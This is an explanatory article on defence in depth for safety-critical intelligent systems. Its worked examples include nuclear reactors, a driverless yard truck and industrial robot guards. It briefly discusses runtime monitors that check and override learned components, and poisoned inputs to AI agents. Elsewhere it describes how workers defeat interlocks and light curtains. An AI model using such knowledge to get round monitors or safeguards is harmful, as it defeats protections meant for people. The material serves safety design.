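# Defence in depth for safety-critical intelligent systems: physical and organisational barriers

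## What defence in depth and safety barriers are

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several safety barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident. Nuclear engineers gave the idea its present form. In a water-cooled power reactor, the hazard is the radioactive material that builds up in the fuel. This material has to pass four physical barriers to reach the public: the solid fuel, which retains much of the material in its structure; the cladding, a sealed metal tube around the fuel; the circuit of vessels and pipes that carries the cooling water; and the containment, a building strong enough to withstand pressure from inside.

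Machinery and people protect those barriers. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three systems that nuclear plants usually arrange in layers. An operational control system runs the reactor from day to day. If the reactor drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system corrects it without stopping production. If the reactor still crosses a safety limit, a shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system is there to make emergency shutdowns rarer, because they are disruptive and expensive. Operators with accident procedures back up the machinery, and public authorities with plans for shelter and evacuation back up the operators.

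Engineers now apply the same practice to machines whose behaviour comes partly from training on data. The trained part is called a learned component, and a machine or program that uses one to perceive, decide or act is called an intelligent system. Safety barriers include a fence around an industrial robot, a boundary that a delivery drone may not cross, a permit that a supervisor must sign before a plant restarts, and a rule that a software agent must wait for approval before spending money. Together, these barriers determine where, when and how fast such a system may operate, and who may authorise it.

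### The five levels

The standard account of defence in depth is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG-10 distinguishes barriers, the four physical enclosures around the radioactive material, from levels, the equipment and procedures that keep those enclosures working. According to the report, barriers alone are not enough because they do not protect themselves. A loss of cooling, for example, can damage the fuel, the cladding and eventually the containment in a single sequence.

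Early reactors had three levels of defence. The first was a margin between the conditions designers expected and those at which equipment would fail. The second was control and protection systems that responded to abnormal operation before it became an accident. The third was engineered safety features for accidents the designers had foreseen. Two accidents then showed the limits of planning only for foreseen accidents. Three Mile Island, in the United States in 1979, ended in a severe core melt and showed how much safety depends on human factors, the interface between operators and machine, and containment that holds for a long time. Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, showed what inadequate defence in depth can lead to, and drew attention to regulators, safety culture and emergency planning outside the plant. By 1988 the advisory group had a five-level scheme, which INSAG-10 elaborated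 by stating the objective of each level and the means of achieving it.

| Level | Objective | Essential means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; other surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis (those the designers planned for) | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
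| 4 | Control severe conditions: halt the accident's progress and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences of a significant release | Emergency response outside the plant |

A pipe in the cooling circuit can illustrate all five levels. At Level 1, the designers choose a sound material and a generous margin of strength. At Level 2, inspectors look for degradation while the plant is in service, and automatic systems hold pressure and temperature within limits. If the pipe still breaks, the protection system starts the Level 3 safety systems to prevent core damage. If those fail, the staff improvise at Level 4 with whatever the site has, including any source of fresh water. Level 5 protects people outside the site through sheltering, evacuation and control of foodstuffs.

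Prevention has priority because a plant generally performs worse, and less predictably, once it has left its normal state, so early measures tend to work better than late ones. The group also ruled that operators may not justify running with one element missing by pointing to the others that remain, and that designers may not use accident management to excuse weak design at earlier levels. In some cases a second level is not feasible. For example, no independent level protects against a sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, so engineers compensate with better materials, extra margins and regular inspection.

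Nearly thirty years later, the advisory group revisited the scheme for a new generation of small reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). The group kept all five levels but concluded from experience that plants need more independence between the levels and that mitigation deserves as much attention as prevention.

### What counts as a barrier

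Outside the nuclear industry, the word "barrier" soon came to cover far more than walls and vessels. Norwegian regulators required offshore oil companies to know which barriers they had and what each was for, but never clearly defined the term, and specialists disagreed about its meaning. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) surveyed usage across several industries, found no common definition and proposed one. He defined a safety barrier as any means, physical or not, planned to prevent, control or mitigate an accident or other undesired event. "Planned" means that reducing risk is at least one of its purposes. To prevent is to make a hazardous event less likely, to control is to limit its extent or duration, and to mitigate is to reduce its effects.

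Three further terms separate a barrier's purpose from what it consists of. A barrier function is what the barrier has to achieve, best expressed as a verb and a noun, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". A barrier system carries out that function. A barrier element is a part of the system that cannot perform the function alone. On an oil platform, the function might be to close the flow of gas after a leak, the system might consist of gas detectors, a logic unit and a valve, and a single detector would be an element. If the system has spare detectors, it will still work when one fails. One piece of equipment can also serve two purposes. A pipe carries oil and gas, but it also has the barrier function of keeping them out of the air, which is sometimes the more critical purpose.

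This definition is so wide that almost anything could qualify, so Sklet adds a test. A barrier function must have a direct and significant effect on whether an accident happens or how bad it is. Anything with only an indirect effect is a risk-influencing factor. If a second fitter checks the first fitter's work on a flange (a bolted pipe joint), the check is a barrier, while the second fitter's competence is a factor that makes the check better or worse. The test matters most for organisational barriers, which are rules, permissions and checks by people that directly block a path to an accident. It includes a permit required before work can start but excludes good morale. The IAEA's scheme similarly treats safety culture as a prerequisite for every level rather than as a level itself.

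Sklet then divides barrier systems into passive and active ones. A passive barrier works without having to act. It may be physical, like a fence, a firewall or a containment vessel, or human and operational, like a rule that keeps people at a safe distance. An active barrier has to change state when something happens, so it needs some form of sensing, decision and action. It may be technical, like a relief valve or an automatic shut-off with its own sensors and logic, or human, like an independent check of someone's work. Many active barriers combine technical and human elements, as when an alarm sounds and an operator closes the valve.

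Unlike this classification, the one that Erik Hollnagel proposed and Sklet reviews shows which barriers depend on people's behaviour. A wall physically blocks an action, and an interlock withholds a condition that the action needs. A warning sign works only if someone reads it and responds, and a rule works only on someone who knows it. An engineer who uses a sign where a wall could stand therefore makes safety depend on the behaviour that the barrier was meant to constrain.

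Sklet recommends five attributes for judging how good a barrier is, which its class alone does not show. They are whether the barrier achieves its function, how reliably it does so, how fast it responds, whether it survives accident conditions, and what triggers it. The first two, effectiveness and reliability, are easy to confuse. An emergency valve that always closes but leaks slightly is perfectly reliable but only partly effective. A gas detector that always sounds when gas reaches it is also reliable, but gas may never reach it if it is installed in the wrong corner.

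Sklet's definition does not require a barrier to work regardless of what else has failed. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, does require this of an independent protection layer, so many safety barriers in Sklet's sense would not qualify as one.

### Energy, events and Swiss cheese

These definitions rest on two ways of thinking about accidents. In the energy model, which James Gibson introduced in 1961 and William Haddon developed, an accident is a harmful transfer of energy from a source to a vulnerable target. Engineers can prevent the harm by acting on the source, putting an obstacle between source and target, protecting the target, or keeping the two apart in space or time. With a robot arm, for example, lowering the speed reduces the energy, a fence blocks it, and a rule that nobody enters the cell during operation separates the arm and the worker in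 time.

In the process model, an accident is a sequence of events, and a barrier is anything that stops one event from leading to the next. Sklet illustrates the model with a fire on an offshore platform. Corrosion or a badly assembled flange causes a gas leak, the gas ignites, and the fire kills people. Monitoring and inspection can reveal the corrosion. Checks by the fitter and by someone else, and a leak test, can reveal the bad flange. Once gas is escaping, a process shutdown reduces the release, and cutting power to ignition sources may prevent a fire. If a fire starts, water sprays fight it and escape routes let people leave.

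The energy model leaves out most of those barriers, because an inspector, for example, does not stand between the flames and the crew. Its strength is that it applies even when nobody has foreseen the sequence of events. A fence stops a robot arm whatever made it swing. Intelligent systems need both models. A mobile robot carries energy that an obstacle can block, but a software agent that deletes records or moves money does harm through a series of permitted steps, and barriers fit most naturally between those steps. In the process model, however, the labels "prevention" and "control" depend on which event the analyst starts from. An automatic shutdown on high pressure prevents a gas release, but if the analysis starts with the overpressure, the same shutdown controls an event already under way.

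The best-known illustration of the process view is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its holes are weaknesses that open, close and shift. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard, but an accident occurs when holes in all the slices line up for a moment. The image spread widely. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* reports that Ronald Westrum, a safety expert, told an American advisory committee in 2000 about a conference where six speakers in a row showed it.

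Reason mainly wanted to draw attention away from the last person to make a mistake. He distinguished active failures, the unsafe acts of people at the front line, from latent failures, which other people left in the system long before. If a pharmacist hands over the wrong drug because two drugs in near-identical boxes were stored side by side, handing it over is the active failure and the decision to store them that way is the latent one. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set out the four levels at which Reason looked for missing or broken barriers: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the influence of the organisation as a whole.

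The Swiss cheese model is a good reminder that every barrier has weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to some kinds of accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-events model, like the row of falling dominoes that Heinrich proposed in the 1930s, and notes that a model's assumptions shape what an analysis finds. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model will look for barriers that failed, but in some accidents none did. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that many failures of complex systems arise from unexpected interactions among parts that all work as specified. Their examples include Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, although they allow that a component fault sometimes set off the interaction.

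Real barriers can affect one another, unlike the slices in the Swiss cheese model. Adding a fire-suppression system creates a new hazard, because the system itself may fail. The requirements for good barriers collected by Sklet include that activating one barrier must not disable another or cause a different accident. The model also assumes that holes open and close at random, so it doesn't account for a flood or fire that opens holes in several slices at once. The independence of barriers therefore needs separate study.

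### Why learned components make barriers more important

All of this was in place before machine learning reached safety-critical machines. According to the June 2025 revision of Bloomfield and Rushby's report, learned components change the evidence engineers can offer for a machine before they let it run.

Their argument starts with how rare failures must be. The target for a commercial aircraft is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need some 115,000 years of testing to support that figure by testing alone. Aircraft can be certified because engineers also gain confidence from understanding what they have built. They identify the hazards, write requirements that address them, show that the design meets the requirements, and show that the software implements the design. If that work gives them good reason to believe that few or no faults remain,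 a feasible amount of testing can complete the case for safety.

A learned component removes most of this second source. Its behaviour emerged from adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until it performed well on a set of examples, so nobody wrote down the reasons for that behaviour. Its developers hope that it will do equally well on similar new cases, but they have no strong method to guarantee it. They therefore have to rely on testing more than would be justified even for conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge that this is still some way from the understanding an engineer would need.

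Engineers of dependable systems can avoid faults altogether, tolerate them by catching an error before it does damage, or manage the failure so that it ends in a safe state, as when a faulty train comes to a halt. Conventional safety-critical software relies mainly on avoidance. For learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on tolerance instead. They add a monitor, a separate device or program that checks the component's behaviour during operation and can override it. (They call it a guard, a word that machine builders use for a fence.) Checking that a controller is behaving safely now is a much narrower task than proving in advance that it will do so in every situation. The check requires only a reliable measurement of the property that matters, while the proof requires an understanding of the controller.

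The clearest case for safety barriers is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can establish where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, however opaque the learned controller is. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a check possible. For example, a driverless shuttle no longer has to recognise pedestrians and cars if it is moved from a shared road to its own isolated track.

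A self-driving car on an ordinary street is hard to protect this way. Its monitor has to locate other road users, and the best available way to do that is with another learned component. A simple automatic brake does not need a learned component, but it addresses only forward collisions, which are one of many kinds of accident (one American study of human drivers' accidents sorted them into 37 categories). Abrupt braking is also not always an acceptable response. With better perception, the car could detect danger earlier and respond more gently.

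That is the strongest practical reason for the opposing strategy, which seeks assurance in the learned component itself. Its supporters rely on careful training and fine-tuning, restrictions built into the model, and automated examination of its behaviour. For a vehicle's perception system, they might list hazards and requirements, gather training data that covers all of them, and argue that the result is fit for use. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective and their own the dependability perspective. They welcome the work but doubt that it yields assurance for most current applications. Changes to an image too small for a human to notice can still make a classifier change its answer, and the techniques that guarantee against this have so far scaled only to relatively simple systems. Even a classifier that is stable under such changes can give wrong answers. Bloomfield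 and Rushby also complain that advocates often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence it calls for.

They see practice as a spectrum and do not conclude that one side should win. A design's place on the spectrum depends on how much credit its safety argument takes for the good behaviour of the learned parts, from none at the dependability end to full credit at the other. In between, they envisage monitors that use some machine learning to perceive the world, checked by simpler monitors, down to a last one that engineers have built and assured by conventional means. The intermediate monitors may be only moderately reliable. Their purpose is to make the crude last resort rarely necessary, much as the limitation system does in a reactor.

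The claim that testing cannot show failures to be extremely rare is close to arithmetic, and is firmer than the claim that understanding cannot fill the gap. The second claim is a judgement about the state of a research field in 2025, and better tools for examining trained models could weaken it. The argument also depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby accept testing on its own for everyday risks, so a learned component whose worst mistake is a nuisance may need no monitor. Where failure could kill, anyone who wants to leave the barriers out has to justify it.

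Writers on general-purpose AI have reached similar conclusions without starting from aircraft or reactors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025)

 argues against relying on a single, extremely dependable safety technique, since no known technique is dependable enough. The paper includes a simple calculation: one technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of one in a hundred, while ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent and that harm requires all ten to fail. Almost everything in that result hangs on the proviso about independence, and Bloomfield and Rushby call such multiplication simplistic.

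Layers also differ in what they can catch. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, treats protections at different stages of an agent's work as complementary. If an attacker has poisoned the information an agent reads, a check on its final actions cannot fully undo the damage. An agent that perceives its situation correctly can still form a harmful plan, and stopping that plan requires a constraint on the agent's planning or a check when it acts.

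## How operating limits are set and barriers chosen

To choose barriers for a particular machine, a designer usually first identifies the hazards and states the conditions in which the machine may run. The designer then traces the ways an accident could happen, places barriers on those paths, and specifies how well each barrier must perform. Designers often have to return to an early step because of something they discover at a later one.

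One example is a driverless truck that moves trailers between a gate and a row of loading docks in a freight yard. The fence around the yard has one gate for vehicles and another for people on foot. A learned component interprets images from the onboard cameras and chooses the truck's path. The truck normally operates alone in the yard, but workers sometimes go in to connect a trailer's air hoses or repair a lamp. A supervisor in a cabin starts and stops the truck. The accident to prevent is the truck striking a worker.

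### Hazards and their setting

Recognising that a moving truck is a hazard is easier than finding the situations in which it could meet a person. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-phase process for this kind of work, developed at the University of York. The process begins with the operating context, because the same machine can have different hazards in different places. For example, a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home poses different dangers from an identical robot in a factory, and requires different remedies.

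The York engineers then look for hazards one scenario at a time, because a complex setting is too varied for a single list. For the truck, the scenarios would include reversing towards a dock while a worker connects hoses, restarting after a stop, and meeting a visiting driver who has left his cab. The designers use these scenarios to write a safe operating concept, which describes in general terms how the machine stays safe in normal running, in difficult conditions and after failures. Safety requirements and the detailed design follow. The remaining phases deal with component failures, operation outside the intended context, and testing. The process ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

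The list of scenarios is the weak point, because nobody can prove that it is complete. McDermid and colleagues treat its sufficiency as a separate concern.

### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it may operate. The term comes from automated driving. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition for any AI-based system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes the operational domain, which is the vehicle's actual surroundings, from the operational design domain, which is the part of those surroundings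 in which engineers designed the vehicle to operate safely. For an automated truck in a yard, snow at midnight is part of the operational domain whether or not the truck may run in it.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides a design domain into two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their permitted ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters affect one another, as a car's speed affects how tightly it can turn. The truck's taxonomy might allow speeds up to 15 kilometres an hour, loads up to 30 tonnes and rain up to some measured rate. These ranges alone would also permit the worst combination, which is top speed with a full load in the heaviest permitted rain. The ontology excludes that combination by lowering the speed limit as load and rain increase.

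Such relationships are hard to write down in advance, especially when they depend on something like weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often choose a learned component precisely because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Limits that suit a vehicle may also not match those of its learned component. "No heavy rain" is a clear rule for the truck, but its cameras might work adequately in the rain and then poorly an hour later in low sun on wet concrete.

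Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions x₁, x₂ and so on, if it belongs in the domain, becomes the centre of a smooth bump. The bump's height αᵢ(x) is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 as conditions x become less similar. The heights combine into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

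If the bumps for two recorded drives have heights of 0.5 and 0.4 at the present conditions, and all other drives are too different to count, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The system is inside its domain if the score reaches a threshold. The engineers decide how often they will accept a false exclusion, then set the threshold using data they held back. Conditions known to lie outside the domain must score below the threshold, so the procedure narrows the nearby bumps until those conditions do.

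The method always gives the same answer for the same data, which helps a certifier. The researchers tried it on artificial test cases and one aviation problem. A log of past driving records which conditions the truck met, but somebody still has to judge which of them it handled safely.

While the truck is running, something must also detect when conditions leave the domain, and the truck must then reach a safe state. Christensen and colleagues leave neural networks out of this detection task because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. McDermid and colleagues add that designers cannot assume a machine will always stay inside its domain, and that handing control to a person may be impracticable. If a gauge measures rain above the limit, the truck can fairly easily reach a safe state by slowing down, stopping and applying its brakes, but an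 aircraft has no safe state as convenient as this.

### Micro-domains

With a single domain, the designer must assume the worst conditions found anywhere in it. If the truck may meet ice anywhere, it has to keep a following distance suitable for ice everywhere. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes dividing the domain into many small regions, called micro-domains, within which the important parameters have tight bounds. Engineers then calculate the worst-case following distance separately for each region. Conditions outside the whole domain fall into defensive regions, where the vehicle stays as safe as it can after something has forced it out of its permitted conditions.

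Bloomfield and Rushby extend the idea to monitors. In slow traffic, a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, cameras that look further ahead and a gentler reduction in speed would work better. They therefore suggest several conventionally engineered monitors, each specialised for one micro-domain, and a detector that selects the right one. A specialised monitor should raise fewer false alarms and intervene more gently.

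The yard might have three micro-domains, with speed limits of 15 kilometres an hour in the outer lane when dry, 8 in the same lane in rain, and 5 beside the docks. Under any other combination of conditions, the truck must stop. Engineers add each new condition separately, once they can show that the truck copes with it, and a good record in the dry does not justify driving in rain. The drawback is that safety now depends on choosing the right micro-domain. In a yard, this choice can be based on surveyed positions and a rain gauge, without machine learning. If the two instruments disagree or stop reporting, the truck should fall back to the strictest limits.

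### Drawing the accident paths

A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident could develop around one central event. In the truck's diagram, that event is the truck moving towards a worker, whom it will hit unless something intervenes. Lines run from the causes on the left to the central event, and from there to the consequences on the right. Each barrier is drawn across the line it can interrupt. Sklet's drawing of the offshore fire has much the same layout.

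On the left are four causes:

- *A worker walks in while the truck is running.* The fence blocks most routes, and a switch on the pedestrian gate cuts the truck's drive when the gate opens.
- *The learned component fails to recognise a worker who has permission to be there.* A position limit, enforced by a conventional navigation unit, keeps the truck out of any dock lane in which someone is working.
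- *The supervisor restarts the truck with somebody still inside.* Each worker takes a numbered tag on entering, and the truck cannot start until every tag is back on its hook.
- *The truck carries on after conditions have left its design domain.* The rain gauge and a light sensor stop it.

The consequences on the right range from a near miss to a death. A laser scanner with simple, conventional logic applies the brakes for any object ahead, however the learned component interprets it. If the truck still touches someone, a pressure strip on the bumper cuts the drive. The low speed limit reduces the energy of the impact, and first-aiders on the site reduce the harm afterwards. Training for the supervisor and cleaning for the scanner are risk-influencing factors, so they do not belong across the lines as barriers.

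The diagram shows gaps. A cause needs attention if its line reaches the knot without crossing any barrier, or after crossing only rules. The diagram is less good at showing connections between lines. For example, it does not show that the gate switch and the scanner draw power from the same battery.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

A bow-tie also encourages its users to think of causes as failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents come from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as specified.

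The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands whom and what information comes back. The drawing should include people and organisations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise defines an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. In the yard, the supervisor commands a dispatch program, which commands the truck's controller, which commands the engine and brakes. Tags, sensors and cameras carry information back up.

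For every command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- *Nobody gives the command when it is needed.* The scanner watches the ground ahead of the cab, so it does not order a stop when the trailer swings across a worker during a turn.
- *The command itself creates the hazard.* The dispatch program orders the truck to pull away from a dock while a worker stands between two trailers.
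- *The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.* The supervisor unlocks the pedestrian gate before the truck has come to rest.
- *The command ends too soon or lasts too long.* The scanner holds the brakes on while it detects a worker. The worker crouches below the beam to pick up a tool, the area ahead appears clear, and the truck moves off.

In the last case the scanner measured correctly, the brakes released on command and the truck followed its route, so a search for failed components would find no cause. The analyst's final step is to explain how each unsafe command could arise and write a constraint against it. Here the constraint is that after a protective stop the truck must remain still until a person who can see the whole path restarts it. According to Sklet's survey, Leveson calls such a device a lockin, meaning something that preserves a system state.

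The York process makes a related distinction, with one analysis for errors in the machine's picture of the world and another for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. Improving only the truck's vision does not address the second kind. STPA produces constraints but no probabilities, so it cannot show how much protection a barrier gives. Most designers will want to use it alongside the bow-tie, where they can then add the new causes to the lines.

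### Choosing among possible barriers

Several barriers could interrupt the same path, and removing a danger is normally better than containing it. Sklet reports a useful order for considering the options from ARAMIS, a European project on major industrial hazards: avoid, prevent, control and protect. Avoiding means changing the design so that the cause disappears, for example by fitting trailers with couplings that connect without a worker. The other three correspond to Sklet's prevention, control and mitigation. In the yard, the fence and the tags prevent, the scanner controls and the pressure strip protects.

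A second consideration, which matters more for learned components, is whether a barrier outside the component can distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. This is possible for the drone described earlier, which is confined to a fixed block of airspace. Railways offer a working precedent. McDermid and colleagues cite the driverless Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and signals govern train movements. They note that such systems have a good safety record.

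Simple outer limits work much less well for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a learned component recommends drug doses, a fixed maximum would catch the grossest errors, but a dose that harms one patient may be what another needs, so no simple limit separates the safe recommendations from the unsafe ones. A check that could separate them would have to assess the individual patient, which is the same problem the component has to solve. More of the safety therefore has to come from the design of the learned component itself, which is the subject of *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021).

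The yard truck is a similar case to the drone. Its scanner does not have to distinguish a worker from a cardboard box, because stopping for a box does little more than delay the truck by a minute. Without a fence to keep people out, the truck would stop so often that someone would be tempted to switch the scanner off.

### Grading the risk: the nuclear regulators' approach

Designers also need to decide how much protection is enough. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States observed that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, so engineers may have to base their confidence on the surrounding architecture. One suggestion is to have conventional systems limit the component's outputs. If every output within the limits is safe,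 an unexpected failure inside the component may do no harm.

The three regulators sort uses of AI into four regions by how significant a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. Where a failure could be serious, low and high autonomy differ mainly in how much time people have to intervene. People can check the output of a design tool before anyone acts on it, but may have no chance to check a control algorithm. Even a use that looks harmless can affect safety. An AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine could cause more turbine trips, each followed by a reactor shutdown, which would place extra demands on the safety systems.

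In March 2026, the consultancy Adelard developed this scheme for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) contains two tables. One grades risk by autonomy. Systems that only inform or advise are low, systems with limited control are medium, and fully autonomous systems are high. These grades are relative, and Adelard warns that advice which misleads operators during a critical decision can still be very dangerous. The other table combines the effect of a failure with the difficulty of noticing it:

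| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A detectable failure is one that conventional monitors catch easily or that is obvious to a person. An undetectable failure may be plausible but wrong, and goes unnoticed until it begins to harm other parts of the plant. Adelard left the frequency of failures out of the table because it is so hard to estimate for learned components.

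The truck's grades in the two tables depend on its design. If the learned component alone is responsible for avoiding people, the truck is fully autonomous, which is high in the first table. The design is also high in the second, because missing a worker defeats the safety function completely and the failure is hard to notice when the truck's display shows an empty lane. Adding the fence, gate switch, position limit and scanner leaves the learned component with only limited control, which is medium in the first table. If these other barriers perform the safety function, the component's failures have a minor impact and the scanner reveals most of them, which is low in the second table. The crouching worker raises that grade to medium, since neither the component nor the scanner detects a problem. Adelard wrote the tables for plant control systems, so applying them to the truck is an analogy,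 and the lower grades are only as reliable as the evidence for the added barriers.

The route map then describes four classes of deployment, beginning with the least risky:

1. *Minimal safety risk.* The component performs no safety function and cannot interfere with one. Examples are maintenance predictions and a chat assistant for operators.
2. *A safety-related risk that the wider system can bound.* Hard limits constrain the component, and conventional monitors catch most of its failures.
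3. *Some safety-related risk that is difficult to bound.* Conventional monitors cannot fully check the behaviour, but the consequences are low enough to tolerate, for example because the system has a safe state.
4. *Safety-critical use under constraints.* A failure would be serious, and the operator must justify the use by showing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The constraints might rule out full autonomy without effective human supervision.

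The truck belongs in the second class if it has its barriers. In a yard open to pedestrians, it belongs in the fourth class, if anyone can justify that design at all. It can always stop, but it doesn't fit the third class because a safe state is little help if the truck fails to detect the person in front of it, and a death is not a low consequence.

Adelard recommends starting with simpler, less critical uses and trialling methods for limited control before full autonomy. Neither document is binding. ONR (2026) published further findings in May, after workshops with more than 20 people from ten organisations, and said the findings were not a formal regulatory position either.

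### Specifying each barrier

Suppliers and inspectors need more than a label such as "laser scanner with automatic braking" to know what to build or test. Specifying Sklet's five attributes for the barrier turns the label into requirements. The figures below are illustrative.

For *effectiveness*, the scanner and brakes must stop the truck before it touches any object more than 20 centimetres high, anywhere the cab or trailer will sweep, with any permitted load and in any permitted rain. This requirement covers two of the cases that STPA found, the swinging trailer and the crouching worker.

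For *reliability*, the requirement might be no more than one failure to stop in 1,000 demands. The ARAMIS project distinguished the confidence a design deserves from the confidence it deserves in service, which poor management may have lowered. The specification should therefore state how often someone must clean and test the scanner. It should also limit false stops, which interrupt work and make people lose patience with the device.

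*Response time* is the time from the deviation that should activate the barrier until the barrier's function is complete. For the truck, it runs from when a person enters its path until the wheels have stopped, including any delay before the scanner detects the person. At 5 kilometres an hour the truck covers about 1.4 metres every second, so half a second of extra processing reduces the clearance by 0.7 metres.

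*Robustness* matters most for the pressure strip, which must cut the drive even if the first impact crushes part of it. A broken cable must also cut the drive, just as a touch does. The fence needs to be robust too if a trailer might roll into it.

The *triggering event* for the scanner must be its own measurement of an object in the truck's path. If the brakes depended on the learned component to report a person, they would fail when that component missed someone, which is the case they were fitted for. The fence needs no trigger because it works continuously. A worker's request to enter triggers the tag check, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

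## Guards, interlocks and protective stops around robots

The first robot in a car plant started work in 1961, lifting parts out of a die-casting machine. According to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), early industrial robots mostly worked in cages or cells that kept people out. Many newer robots share the floor with workers, so engineers also use safeguards that stop or slow the robot when someone approaches, or limit how hard it can hit them.

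ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers guards, interlocks and protective stops. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised it in 2025. Part 2, which deals with complete robot installations, now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people (ISO, 2025). The revised standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because the danger depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. For example, an arm carrying a hot metal bolt is more dangerous than the same arm carrying a box of tissues.

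### From the fence to the force limit

A fixed fence gives the strongest separation. As a passive barrier, it detects nothing and works whatever the robot does, provided it is high enough, strong enough and far enough away. People defeat it by climbing over, reaching through a gap or removing a panel. It doesn't protect anyone who is already inside, and the robot can trap them against it. In 1984 a die-casting operator in the United States entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes what appears to be the same accident, in which the back of the robot pinned the man against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience of die-casting and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. ISO 10218-2 now has a section on preventing people from becoming trapped inside the protected space.

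People enter through an interlocked gate in the fence. When a switch detects that the gate has opened, the control system triggers a protective stop, which is an automatic stop in response to a protective device. If a person could reach the robot before it stops, a lock can hold the gate shut until the movement has ended. Workers sometimes defeat the switch with a spare actuator, the part on the gate that the switch senses, so that the control system treats the gate as closed when it is open. Even when nobody has tampered with it, the switch detects only the gate, so if someone walks in and the gate swings shut, a colleague could unknowingly restart the robot with them inside. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, therefore requires extra protection against a restart wherever a whole person can fit inside (ISO, 2024). Unless other sensors detect people in the cell, the designer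 must also check that nobody inside can reach out and press the reset button.

Where people or parts pass often, a light curtain can replace a section of fence. It consists of a row of light beams between a transmitter and a receiver, and it stops the robot when something breaks a beam. Since it cannot hold anyone back, it has to stand far enough away for the robot to stop before the person arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the rule:

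S = K × T + D + Z

Here S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from when the beam is broken until the danger has ended. D is how far a body part can get past the beams before they respond, and Z is any supplementary allowance. K is 2.0 metres a second for an arm and 1.6 for a walking person. If T is 0.4 seconds and D and Z add up to 0.1 metres, the arm speed gives a distance of 0.9 metres. The standard permits using the walking speed instead when the arm speed gives more than 0.5 metres, which here reduces the distance to 0.74 metres.

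People can defeat a light curtain by reaching over, under or between the beams. They can also reach the robot before it stops if they run, jump or fall towards it, since ISO's safe-distance calculations do not consider these movements. Muting automatically suspends the curtain while a pallet passes through, so someone can walk in beside the load if the muting sensors cannot distinguish a person from a pallet.

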